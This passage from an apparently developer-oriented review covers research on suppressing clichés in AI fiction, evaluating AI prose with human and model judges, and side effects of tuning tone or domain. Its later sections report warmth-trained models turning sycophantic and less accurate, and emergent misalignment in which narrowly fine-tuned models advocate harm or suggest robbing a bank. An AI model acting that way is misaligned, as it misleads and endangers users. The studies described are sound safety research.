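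Candussio and colleagues tried a broad ban on any token that could begin a forbidden word or a related word. Gemma's compliance rose to 98.5 per cent, but the ban also removed harmless words that shared a few letters with the forbidden ones. A model still has plenty of alternatives when only five words are forbidden, but a list of several thousand clichés can block much of the language.

### Backtracking

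The Antislop sampler avoids this problem by waiting until the model has written the whole forbidden pattern. It works as follows:

1. The model writes normally while the program records each token and the probabilities of the alternatives.
2. The program searches the text for words and phrases on the list. It can also search for constructions with variable parts, such as "It's not X, it's Y".
3. When it finds one, it deletes the text back to the first token of the pattern.
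4. It lowers the probability of that token.
5. It discards alternatives that are much less likely than the best remaining one, then draws again.
6. If it draws the same token again, it lets the pattern stand, so that it doesn't loop forever.

A ban on "a testament to" therefore leaves "last will and testament" alone. The formula for the fourth step is

p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

where s is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. At 0 nothing changes. A strength of 0.2 divides the probability by 100, and a strength of 1 divides it by ten billion, which is in effect a complete ban.

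In an example from Paech and colleagues, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving when "tapestry" is on the list. After "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and "Mural" 0.0005. Setting s to 0.2 lowers "Tapestry" to 0.0099. The program discards any token with less than a tenth of the top probability, so the cutoff here is 0.00099. That rules out "Mural", and the essay can still be about tapestries.

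The same setting removes the cliché from a story. Suppose the model has written "Her life was a rich" and gives "tapestry" a probability of 0.6, "mixture" 0.1 and "mess" 0.05. The setting lowers "tapestry" to 0.006. "Mixture" is now the most likely word and the cut-off is 0.01, so "tapestry" is excluded. The program picks "mixture" two times in three and "mess" otherwise.

The program slows generation because it throws away text and starts again, sometimes hundreds of times in one story. It produced 69 per cent less text per second with 1,000 patterns on the list, and 96 per cent less with 8,000. Paech and colleagues consider these worst cases, since few developers need lists that long.

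### Final-token preference optimisation

The developer can avoid the slowdown by training the model not to start these phrases. Each time the sampler backtracks, it produces a training example containing the text so far, the rejected token and several plausible replacements. After "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token might be "Elara" and the replacements "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

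Final-token preference optimisation, or FTPO, trains on this one choice. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), covered earlier, usually compares two whole answers. FTPO's loss has three terms:

loss = L_preference + λ₁ × L_target + λ₂ × L_other

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

**The preference term** pushes each replacement's logit above the rejected token's by a margin, m. If Δ is a replacement's logit minus the logit of the rejected token, "Elara", its penalty is ln(1 + e^(m − Δ)), and its weight is (m − Δ)/m, kept between 0 and 1. The term is the weighted average of the penalties. Here is an example with a margin of 2.

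| Replacement | Lead over "Elara" (Δ) | Penalty | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | −1 | 3.05 | 1 |
| Freya | 1 | 1.31 | 0.5 |
| Isolde | 3 | 0.31 | 0 |

The weighted average is (3.05 + 0.5 × 1.31) / 1.5, or about 2.47. "Isolde" is already far enough ahead, so this term no longer pushes it higher.

**The target term** limits how far the logits of "Elara" and its replacements move from their original values. Each logit can move by a small allowance without penalty. The term squares any movement beyond the allowance and averages the results. With an allowance of 1, a fall of 3 in the logit of "Elara" gives a penalty of (3 − 1)² = 4 before averaging.

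**The term for all other tokens** averages the squares of the changes in their logits, with no allowance. If the logit of "castle" changes by 0.5, its penalty is 0.25. This discourages changes to the rest of the vocabulary's logits during training.

When Paech and colleagues effectively disabled one safeguard, the margin's cut-off, the model's writing quality fell from about 68 to 20 out of 100 and its text collapsed into repeated single words. When they removed another, the target term, quality fell to 40.

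### How the four methods compare

Paech and colleagues tested these methods on Gemma 3 12B with lists of about 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns. GPT-5 scored the writing quality and gave the untreated model 67.8 out of 100.

| Method | Banned patterns removed | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking sampler, strongest setting | 100% | slightly above the untreated model |
| FTPO | 83–92% | 67.3–68.9 |
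| DPO on the same examples | 81–82% | 54.6–63.0 |
| Token bans | not comparable | down to 28 with the longest list |

Quality fell by no more than 1 per cent with FTPO. Paech and colleagues say it fell by 6 to 15 points with DPO, though the scores they list show drops of 5 to 13. Token bans caused misspellings, repetition and incoherent text, and were already unusable with 2,000 patterns.

DPO's result depends partly on its settings. A gentler version, used with a shorter list of patterns, kept the loss of quality below 1 per cent but removed only 75 per cent of the patterns. With the same list, FTPO removed 94 per cent.

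Training with FTPO on the 2,000-pattern list lowered the model's score for long stories from 51.3 to 47.5 and its accuracy on a general knowledge exam by three percentage points. Neither score fell with the 8,000-pattern list. Llama 3.3 70B was easier to damage, so Paech and colleagues trained only its output layer, which removed just 66 per cent of the patterns.

Model judges assign the quality scores, and the main rubric focuses on faults such as bad grammar, incoherence and repetition. It can show that a method damaged the prose, but it is a much weaker test of whether the stories were worth reading.

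### What replaces a suppressed name

Removing one overused name can lead a model to overuse another. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) studied this in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, using 44,782 stories by 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include five things, shown as simple pictures or given by name.

They measured the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name. If name i belongs to cᵢ of the N characters, the chance is

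Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Suppose four out of ten characters are called Tiber and the other six all have different names. The chance that two characters picked at random share a name is (4 × 3) / (10 × 9), or 13 per cent. If banning "Tiber" results in all four being called Hemlock, the count of "Tiber" falls to zero, but the chance of a shared name stays at 13 per cent.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues therefore separated names into those that were common before any remedy and those that became common afterwards. The table gives averages for 19 models.

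| Remedy | Chance of sharing an old favourite | Chance of sharing a new favourite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0% | 0.2% |
| Ban the model's 20 most common names in the prompt | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| Have a reviewing program send back repeated names | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Choose from several sets of names, with a record of past use | 0.0% | 0.4% |

The ban shifted some of the repetition to new names, but total repetition still fell by more than three-quarters. A vague instruction to avoid clichéd names did not reduce repetition. It rose slightly in 13 of the 20 models, and the average change was small enough to be chance.

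Some of the replacement names were strange. In about 200 stories per model, Gemma 3 27B switched from Tiber to Hemlock, which it used 44 times. Ministral 3 14B switched from Elias to Veyra, and Qwen 3.6 35B from Elara to Zog. Llama 3.3 70B had rarely named its characters, but the list seems to have prompted it to start. It used Zorvath 78 times and Zephyrine 73 times. In English, the share of characters with names found in official records fell from 52 to 20 per cent.

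FTPO had a similar weakness. In the FTPO version of Gemma, the chance of a shared name was 4.4 per cent, about half that of the ordinary version. "Elara" was no longer among its three most common names, but "Tiber" was still the most common, and "Flora" became the third most common.

### Results in Spanish

An English list misses much of what models overuse in Spanish. Gemma used "Tiber" 67 times in its English stories, but its most common names in Spanish were "Silas" and "Elías". Across the models, the 50 most common names in one language overlapped little with those in any other. The ban list also made Spanish names less natural, cutting the share found in official records from 65 to 27 per cent. Choosing from several sets of names kept that share at 54 per cent and led to the least repetition in all four languages.

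FTPO training carried over only partly to Spanish. In Spanish stories, the most common names from the FTPO version of Gemma were Mateo and Elena. The ordinary version's most common names were different and appeared more often. That comparison used only about 40 stories per model. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also found that FTPO halved the repetition of sentence openings in English but left the most common Spanish opening unchanged. A developer who publishes in Spanish therefore needs to measure repetition in Spanish separately, and probably needs Spanish training examples.

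### Why models converge

Different companies' models share many of these habits. In Hamilton and Mimno's test, 88.3 per cent of the stories contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara", "clockmaker" and "lighthouse", and just over half had a lighthouse.

Lighthouses are not common in the training data, which rules out the obvious explanation for their overuse. Hamilton and Mimno searched the data for OLMo 3 and found that the 11 words were rare in its web text and that only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in its post-training data contained any of them. The share of stories containing them rose through the stages of post-training, from 3.0 per cent in the supervised fine-tuning examples to 8.0 per cent in the preference data and 10.9 per cent in the reinforcement learning data.

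They suggest that training may steer models away from copyrighted characters and sexual content, which appear in many of the other stories. An old man in a lighthouse would be a safe choice. This is a guess, because they did not test it by retraining the model without the lighthouse stories.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe another explanation from earlier research, that people who rate answers tend to prefer familiar text and that preference training then makes the model even more likely to produce it. Both explanations could be true.

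*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) offers some evidence on the role of preference training. It compared stories written by people and ten models from the same prompts. For each story, an automated method picked which of two others had the more similar plot. When one of the two was by the same model, the method picked it more than 80 per cent of the time for most models. For human stories, it picked another human story only 31 per cent of the time. A version of OLMo 3 7B that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training had the lowest figure of any model, 63 per cent.

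### Restoring variety

Raising the temperature makes unusual choices more likely, but it adds little variety once training has made one choice dominant. If "Elara" has a probability of 0.98 and "Nadia" 0.02 at temperature 1, raising the temperature to 2 still leaves "Elara" at 0.875. When Thennal D K and Hatzel raised it from 0.2 to 1.0, only the OLMo version without preference training became much more varied. They also showed models all the earlier stories and asked for one as different as possible, but the new plots remained much closer to other models' stories than to human ones.

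In verbalized sampling, a more successful method, the model gives several options with an estimated probability for each, and a program then draws one. In the name study, the model first wrote the story with placeholders for the characters' names, then proposed five sets of names. This alone cut the chance of a shared name by 89 per cent. But the method kept no record of earlier stories, and "Elara" remained one Qwen model's most common name through a whole run.

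Mozo Quesada and colleagues added a record of how often the model had used each name. Their program gives each set a weight of

p × e^(−λr)

where p is the model's stated probability, r is the total of the recorded frequencies of the names in the set, and λ controls how much repetition counts against it. Suppose λ is 10. A set with a probability of 0.6 and a repetition score of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.08, while a fresh set with a probability of 0.4 keeps its full 0.4. The program then picks the fresh set 83 per cent of the time.

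A stricter version, shown in the table above, rejects any set that contains a name used for 2 per cent or more of characters, unless every set does. It cut repetition by 95 per cent in total. It works without access to the model's weights or logits, but uses 3.3 times as many tokens per story. It also let models reuse a first name with different surnames, as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did with Kaelen Voss, Kaelen Thorne and Kaelen Vane. When the researchers counted only first names, the strict version was barely better than the reviewing program.

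### What a phrase count misses

A developer can remove every listed phrase and still get the same story each time. *Echoes in AI* (2025) describes 100 continuations by GPT-4 of a short story by Franz Kafka. A developer who counts phrases can find the repeated word "bakery" in them, but not a plot turn that recurs in different words. In the name study, the rate of near-duplicate stories rose from 38 to 71 per cent when the models wrote without the pictures as a starting point, and changing the names did not prevent the rise.

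A language model can find clichés without a fixed list. One measure in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) has a model mark every cliché in an excerpt, then calculates the percentage of words that fall inside the marked phrases. If 12 of 300 words do, the score is 4 per cent. This method can catch phrases that nobody thought to list, but the score depends on what the model classifies as a cliché.

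Neither measure shows whether the replacement is good. If the model changes "her heart hammered against her ribs" to "her pulse knocked at her collarbones", the count for the first phrase falls to zero, but the new phrase is arguably worse.

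## Readers' and writers' judgements of AI style

To find out whether a new phrase is better than the cliché it replaced, a developer has to ask readers. Researchers usually don't tell readers which texts a model wrote, because knowing the source could affect their opinion. The answers also depend on who the readers are.

### Imitating well-known authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* compared passages by trained writers with passages from prompted and fine-tuned models. The researchers recruited 28 writers, almost all from US master's programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors such as Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. For each passage of up to 450 words, the writer received 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style and a summary of what should happen. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

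The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short excerpts, had a model summarise each one, and trained the copy to write the excerpt from the summary. The training data left out the excerpts that the writers had to imitate.

Readers then saw two passages with the same content, one by a person and one by a model, and chose the better-written one. In a second task, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to it in style. The readers were the 28 writers, who served as experts and never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. The table shows how often each group chose the model's passage.

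| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

The percentages for prompted models are calculated from the paper's odds ratios, which make the preferences look larger. Trained writers judging style chose the fine-tuned models' passages only about three times as often as the human ones, but the odds ratio is 8.16. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the model's passage (0.74/0.26) by the odds of choosing the human one (0.26/0.74), which squares the odds.

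Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' preference, while general readers already slightly preferred the prompted models' prose. An AI detector flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages as machine-written, but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Clichés explain a little of the reversal. Trained writers were less likely to choose a prompted passage if the detector flagged it, and the density of clichés accounted for 16 per cent of that link. After fine-tuning, cliché density accounted for almost none of it.

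The two groups also gave different reasons, which *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analysed using the same experiment. General readers often praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. One complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for writing long sentences. Trained writers paid more attention to the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and how the images supported the theme. The fiction developer therefore needs readers who resemble the intended audience, since a prompted model might satisfy people who want an easy read and still be unacceptable to a literary magazine.

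Trained writers also agreed with each other more than general readers did. Kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. On writing quality, kappa among trained writers was 0.41 for prompted passages and 0.67 for fine-tuned ones. Among general readers it was only 0.08 and 0.12. If readers choose both options equally often, a kappa of 0.41 means that two of them agree about 70 per cent of the time, and the general readers' values mean about 55 per cent. An average can still be useful when agreement is low, but a developer needs many readers for each passage. This experiment had about 20 general readers per pair.

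The result for fine-tuning is based on 30 model-written passages, one per author, each compared with three human ones. The human writers were imitating someone else, so the experiment does not show that readers would prefer the models to those writers' own stories, or to the original authors. The models date from 2024. The passages, at 450 words, are also too short to test a plot. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes a similar problem with TTCW, a set of creativity tests for expert readers that was designed for stories of about 1,000 words or more. Some of its questions are about things that shorter stories don't contain.

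### Newer models and labelled stories

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Without knowing which were which, people rated 100 stories by the models and 100 from a Reddit writing forum, an easier standard to match than the work of trained writers. Creativity averaged 3.27 for the models and 3.16 for the human writers on a five-point scale, a difference small enough to be chance. The models scored reliably higher on only two of 11 qualities, authenticity and elaboration.

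In a much larger but less careful comparison, a *New York Times* quiz, 54 per cent of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out that an AI model had also chosen the human passages and that not all of them were especially good.

*Know Your Author* (2026) tested whether labelling a story as AI-written changes how readers rate it, which blind tests can't show. It gave people short fiction labelled as human, labelled as AI or unlabelled. Average ratings were 4.72, 4.52 and 4.37 respectively, with no reliable differences. With about 250 readers split between three groups, the study could have missed a modest drop in ratings caused by the AI label. It also measured only ratings, and the label might still stop people from buying a book they would have enjoyed.

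### The faults that editors find

A developer can learn from a preference which version won, but not what to fix. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), professional writers edited AI prose and labelled the faults in their own words. The researchers grouped 95 per cent of these labels into seven categories. One was purple prose, which included "overwrought", "ornamental" and "too wordy". Others included clichés, needless exposition and poor sentence structure. One kind of edit lengthened the text by adding details that the model had left out, and a list of banned phrases cannot supply those details.

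Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, studied what makes people call a whole text slop. They asked 19 people with backgrounds such as writing, linguistics and computing to define the word, and reduced their answers to seven kinds of fault: irrelevance, low information density, factual errors, bias, repetitive or formulaic structure, incoherence and an unsuitable tone. Three professional copy-editors then read news articles and answers to search queries, some of them written by people. The editors judged whether each text was slop, then marked the faulty passages.

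All seven faults made the label more likely, and irrelevance, low density and tone had the strongest links to it. Factual errors and poor structure mattered most in the answers, while tone, coherence and relevance were among the faults that mattered in the news articles. The study didn't cover fiction, where irrelevance is harder to judge and a false statement may be part of the story.

The editors often marked the same places, with 64 to 80 per cent of one editor's marked passages overlapping with another's, depending on the pair. But they hardly agreed on which texts were slop. Kappas were between −0.12 and 0.11, and a second measure of agreement, which copes better with uncommon labels, was between 0.07 and 0.21. One editor may accept an article with three weak sentences that another would reject. Trained writers choosing between two passages agreed much more, so the fiction developer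 will probably learn more by asking editors to compare stories or mark passages than by asking whether each story is slop.

### Steering toward strangeness

The fiction developer may want prose that has a particular quality as well as no faults. In *Activation Steering for Creative Estrangement*, Vechtomova, French and colleagues tried to make Llama 3.1 8B write stories in which ordinary life seems strange, as in the films of Andrei Tarkovsky and David Lynch. They built a steering vector from 60 pairs of passages. In each pair, one passage describes a scene in plain prose and the other describes a similar scene in a strange, literary way.

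With this vector alone, moderate strengths made the prose more literary but hardly any stranger. Raising the strength from 7.5 to 8 increased a model judge's strangeness score from 2.5 to 3.5 out of 5, but reduced coherence from 3.8 to about 2.7. The researchers then added a second vector at the next layer, built from pairs in which both passages were literary but only one contained an impossible event. With the first vector at a strength of 6 and the second at 3 to 4.5, strangeness was mostly between 2.0 and 3.3, and coherence generally stayed above 2.7. One story included the line "They said the cliff was not there" after describing a woman staring at the cliff she stood on.

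Six people, two artists and four computer science students, read 16 stories blind. Their average strangeness ratings were 3.75 for stories steered with both vectors, 3.46 for stories prompted to use fragmented, experimental prose, 2.04 for stories steered with one vector and 1.42 for stories with no steering. They found all four kinds easy to follow. In paired comparisons, they picked the story steered with both vectors as stranger in 16 of 24 choices. Random choices would give a result at least that high about 8 per cent of the time, and these choices are weaker evidence than 24 independent ones because only six people made them.

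The readers' comments are more informative. Readers remarked on the form of the prompted stories, such as the lower-case letters and line breaks, but pointed to odd events and statements in the steered ones. This suggests that the vectors and the prompt produced different kinds of strangeness, though a prompt asking for impossible events in ordinary sentences might have come closer to the steered stories. The readers judged how strange the stories were, not how good.

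### Model judges compared with people

Human readers are slow and expensive, so developers often use models as judges, as Vechtomova and colleagues did for most of their scores. They checked Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores against GPT-4o's and found that the two ranked the outputs similarly, though both models could still differ from human readers.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested judges on 1,800 pairs of AI-written texts, mostly creative, in English and Chinese. Trained annotators had preferred one text in each pair, and the researchers had removed pairs with obvious errors or large differences in length. General models used as judges picked the annotators' preferred text 53.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A small model trained to predict preferences, which wrote out its reasoning before choosing, reached 81.8 per cent in English. Two similar models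 scored 57 and 63 per cent, so this kind of training doesn't reliably produce a good judge.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer general models on a sample of the same data and found that they did little better. GPT-5.2 agreed with the annotators 53 per cent of the time, or 57 per cent with a written rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed with them 58 per cent of the time with or without the rubric. Model judges may do better on other material. *LitBench* (2025), which uses pairs of stories from Reddit, found that some leading commercial models matched judges trained for the task, though small and open-weight models did poorly.

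Model judges may also favour AI prose. In the experiment by Tutone and colleagues, an open-weight judge gave every AI story 5 out of 5 for creativity and gave the human stories an average of 4.90. A developer couldn't use these scores to compare two steering methods, because both would get full marks. The judge's ratings of surprise in the human stories had almost no relation to readers' ratings. Tutone and colleagues tested only one judge, so others may be less biased.

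Even so, a model judge can be useful for comparing large groups of stories. Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, had six small models write stories from the same requirements, given either all at once or over several turns. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 judged most of the stories. They scored those written from the full instructions 0.48 points higher for structure on a five-point scale. Three human readers, who rated 50 pairs, put the gap at 0.53. On originality, the judges slightly preferred the stories written over several turns, while the readers leaned towards those written from the full instructions.

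Agreement on individual stories was worse. In a separate test with 30 pairs, a model judge agreed with a human reader about which story followed its instructions better in 63 per cent of cases, but about which was better written in only 40 per cent. Ties were allowed, so guessing would give roughly a third. Readers also disagree with each other, which limits how closely a judge can match all of them. Among the three who rated the 50 pairs, agreement ranged from 0.04 for originality to 0.23 for craft on a scale similar to kappa.

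A model judge is therefore a poor way for the fiction developer to choose between two competent versions, though it can still catch badly damaged text.

### Can a developer specify "avoids clichés"?

The disagreement among readers raises the question of whether "avoids clichés" can be a requirement at all, or only a matter of taste.

One argument that a requirement such as "avoid clichés" can be tested is that professionals agree about many of the faults in AI prose. Working separately, writers gave these faults labels that fitted into a few categories, and copy-editors marked many of the same passages. A requirement also doesn't need a definition that settles every case, as long as there is a fair way to test it. A developer could mix 100 of the model's stories with 100 published ones of the same genre and length, and have three editors mark the clichés without knowing the source. The model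 would pass if the passages marked by at least two editors made up no larger a share of its stories than of the published ones. The result could be usable even if the editors disagreed about many phrases.

The objection to the editors' test is that it would miss a stale plot, as a phrase count would. *StoryScope* (2026) used 304 narrative features to compare human stories with stories by five models. After the researchers edited the stories to remove differences in style, a classifier could still tell the two groups apart, scoring 93.9 out of 100. The human stories contained rarer narrative choices. Fine-tuning on whole books also led the trained writers to favour the models' writing, without anyone having to define a cliché.

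The procedure is good enough for a requirement about phrases if the developer names the genre and the kind of editor. It would be harder to extend to plots, because a plot may seem stale only to someone who has read many of the model's other stories. The developer could give each editor 20 stories in a row and ask which felt like repeats.

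## Experiments on what else changes when tone or domain is changed

Readers can usually tell when an answer sounds warmer but may not notice that it has also become less accurate. To find such side effects, researchers change one property of a model and measure others. Training complicates this because it can damage a model regardless of the style being taught. Suppose the medical assistant gets 10 per cent of questions wrong before training and 18 per cent after training on friendly answers. A second copy, trained on the same answers in a neutral tone, gets 13 per cent wrong. Three of the eight extra percentage points are then due to training in general, and five are due to the friendliness. The second copy is a control, and much of the dispute about tone is over which control to use.

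### Training models to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. For training data, they had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 ChatGPT replies in 1,617 conversations with people, instructing it to make the replies warmer and keep the facts the same. The fine-tuned models then wrote free-form answers to questions, and GPT-4o graded the answers.

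| Test | Content | Rise in error rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam questions, reworded as questions about a relative | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories and other false claims | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General facts | 4.9 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent, so these are large increases. The gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 percentage points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. The press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), gives an example in which the models were asked whether the Apollo moon landings were real. The original model answered yes, while the warm one mentioned "lots of differing opinions".

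The press release also reports 10 to 30 per cent more mistakes, but the paper's abstract gives that range in percentage points. An increase in the error rate from 10 to 20 per cent is 10 percentage points, but it doubles the number of mistakes. The range is also higher than the average increase on plain questions, which was about 7 points.

The problem mostly did not show up in standard exam scores. General knowledge and mathematics scores barely changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge.

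As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, which was direct, brief and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. According to the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the cold replies were rewrites of the warm ones. Facts lost in the warm rewriting would therefore usually be missing from the cold replies too, so lost facts probably don't explain the warm models' errors.

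The study tested extreme warmth. The rewriting prompt asked for replies that sounded like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", and that reassured the user and validated their feelings. A model trained to validate feelings may start validating beliefs as well, so milder friendliness might do less harm. When the researchers put similar instructions in a system prompt instead of training the models, the losses were smaller and less consistent, but they still reached 14 points for one model when the user had suggested a wrong answer.

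### Is warmth the cause?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that much of the damage comes from the training conversations, whatever their tone. They trained three small open-weight models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, with either the original replies or warm versions of them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

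| Model | MedQA: before | Neutral training | Warm training | TriviaQA: before | Neutral training | Warm training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 57 | 56 | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| Qwen3 8B | 66 | 63 | 62 | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-R1, small version | 68 | 58 | 59 | 49 | 35 | 44 |

On the medical questions, warm and neutral training caused almost the same losses. On general facts, the warm versions of two models did 4 points worse than the neutral ones, but the warm DeepSeek model did 9 points better.

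Both studies could be right. Shi and colleagues trained smaller models on about ten times as many conversations, so general damage from training was more likely. Their medical test was also multiple choice, which gives a model little chance to soften an unwelcome answer. Their test for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts, could hardly have detected a decline because the untrained models gave the independent answer only 4 to 6 per cent of the time.

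Their next experiment supports the idea that constant warmth does some harm. They replaced the general conversations with 4,803 examples chosen to match the tests. In one version every answer was warm, and in the other the tone depended on the situation: professional for medicine, direct for mathematics, firm with mistaken users and warm for emotional support. MedQA scores changed by at most 2 points with constant warmth and at most 4 with varied tone. But on a test of honesty under pressure, constant warmth lowered all three models' scores by 9 to 23 points. With varied tone, one model's score on that test rose by 20 points and the other two fell by 6 and 8.

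Varying the tone also helped when done through a prompt. Telling GPT-4o mini to be warm all the time cut its accuracy on general facts from 73 to 62 per cent. A prompt that reserved warmth for emotional matters gave the best result of the eight tested. The medical developer could try a similar rule, such as one sentence of sympathy followed by direct advice.

The developer should also test emotional messages, because they can affect even a model that has not been trained to be warm. When Shi and colleagues added expressions of emotion to medical questions, the original Llama model's accuracy fell from 43 to 29 per cent. It sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering.

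### Adapting advice to emotion and literacy

More recent commercial models can follow detailed instructions about tone, but this does not show that their advice stays correct. *Emotional and Literacy Adaptation in Large Language Model–Based Medical Guidance* (Casino, Martínez-Ballesté and Batista, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and the smaller open-weight Gemma 3 27B on a single patient profile and a single question, "Which medical advice should I follow to improve my quality of life?"

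Each prompt specified one of five levels of emotional sensitivity, from blunt to very reassuring, and one of three levels of literacy. With three prompt lengths, this made 45 combinations per model and 180 answers in total. Two of the researchers rated how well each answer matched the requested levels.

The answers closely matched the requested literacy level, with an average error of at most 0.07 levels for any model and prompt length. Emotional tone was harder to control, with average errors from 0.07 to 0.47 levels. The largest was for Gemma with the shortest prompt. Answers also became longer as the requested emotional sensitivity rose, which could make reassuring answers harder to use for people who struggle with reading.

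The models were worse at recognising these levels in their own answers, and often classified very simple text as ordinary. Casino and colleagues suggest that a model might therefore fail to notice when a user needs simple language. But the models rated their own answers, not messages from users, so the study doesn't test this.

The ratings also did not cover medical accuracy. The study used only one general question, so we cannot tell from it whether simplifying an answer about chest pain would remove a warning. To find out, the medical developer would need a clinician to compare several versions of the same urgent advice.

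### Bad examples that affect unrelated subjects

Training on a subject can have stranger side effects than changing the tone. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and even advocated harming people. When training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

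In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The researchers then trained separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked each copy 44 questions designed to reveal malicious behaviour.

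Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects made the model misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obvious ones. One copy, trained on bad advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Rewarding another OpenAI model, o3-mini, for inaccurate advice also caused misalignment in several subjects. When a model is trained against a rubric, a judge that rewards wrong answers might therefore make the model misaligned as well as teach it those answers.

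The effect can also be large in smaller models. Edward Turner and colleagues trained open-weight models on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Wang and colleagues report that models with as few as 14 billion weights could give misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time while remaining coherent.

### The persona explanation

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after the bad training, then steered with the ones that had become more active. One feature, which they called the toxic persona, was most active on speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the retrained copies.

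Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text, including malicious and sarcastic ones. Such a character is likely to give bad medical advice, so strengthening it lowers the training loss on bad medical examples but also brings out its other behaviours, such as recommending crimes.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering a normal model with a single feature caused misalignment in up to 62 per cent of its answers, and steering misaligned models the other way nearly restored them to normal. They then traced the features to web documents about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers made from the same content did. So bad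 example answers probably pose a greater risk to the medical developer than unpleasant training documents.

### Errors in medical training data

A real collection of medical answers will usually contain far fewer errors than these experiments used, and most will be honest mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested mixtures of good and bad answers, each with 6,000 answers in total. Mild misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health answers were subtly wrong, but with insecure code it appeared only at 75 per cent. With 5 per cent bad health answers, they found no misalignment, though the toxic persona feature was already more active. They warn against treating 25 per cent as a safe limit.

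If 100 of the developer's 5,000 example answers are wrong, these results give little reason to expect the assistant to recommend robbing banks. But it may still learn the errors, such as an outdated dose, and repeat them to thousands of people.

Correcting the errors in the training data may be a better remedy than deleting them. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 bad medical answers and as many ordinary chat conversations. Epifano trained other copies on the same data with some of the bad answers deleted or replaced with correct ones. The table shows how often the trained models gave misaligned answers to 56 questions.

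| Change to the bad medical answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| Delete a quarter | 26.8% |
| Correct a quarter | 19.5% |
| Delete half | 26.3% |
| Correct half | 14.1% |

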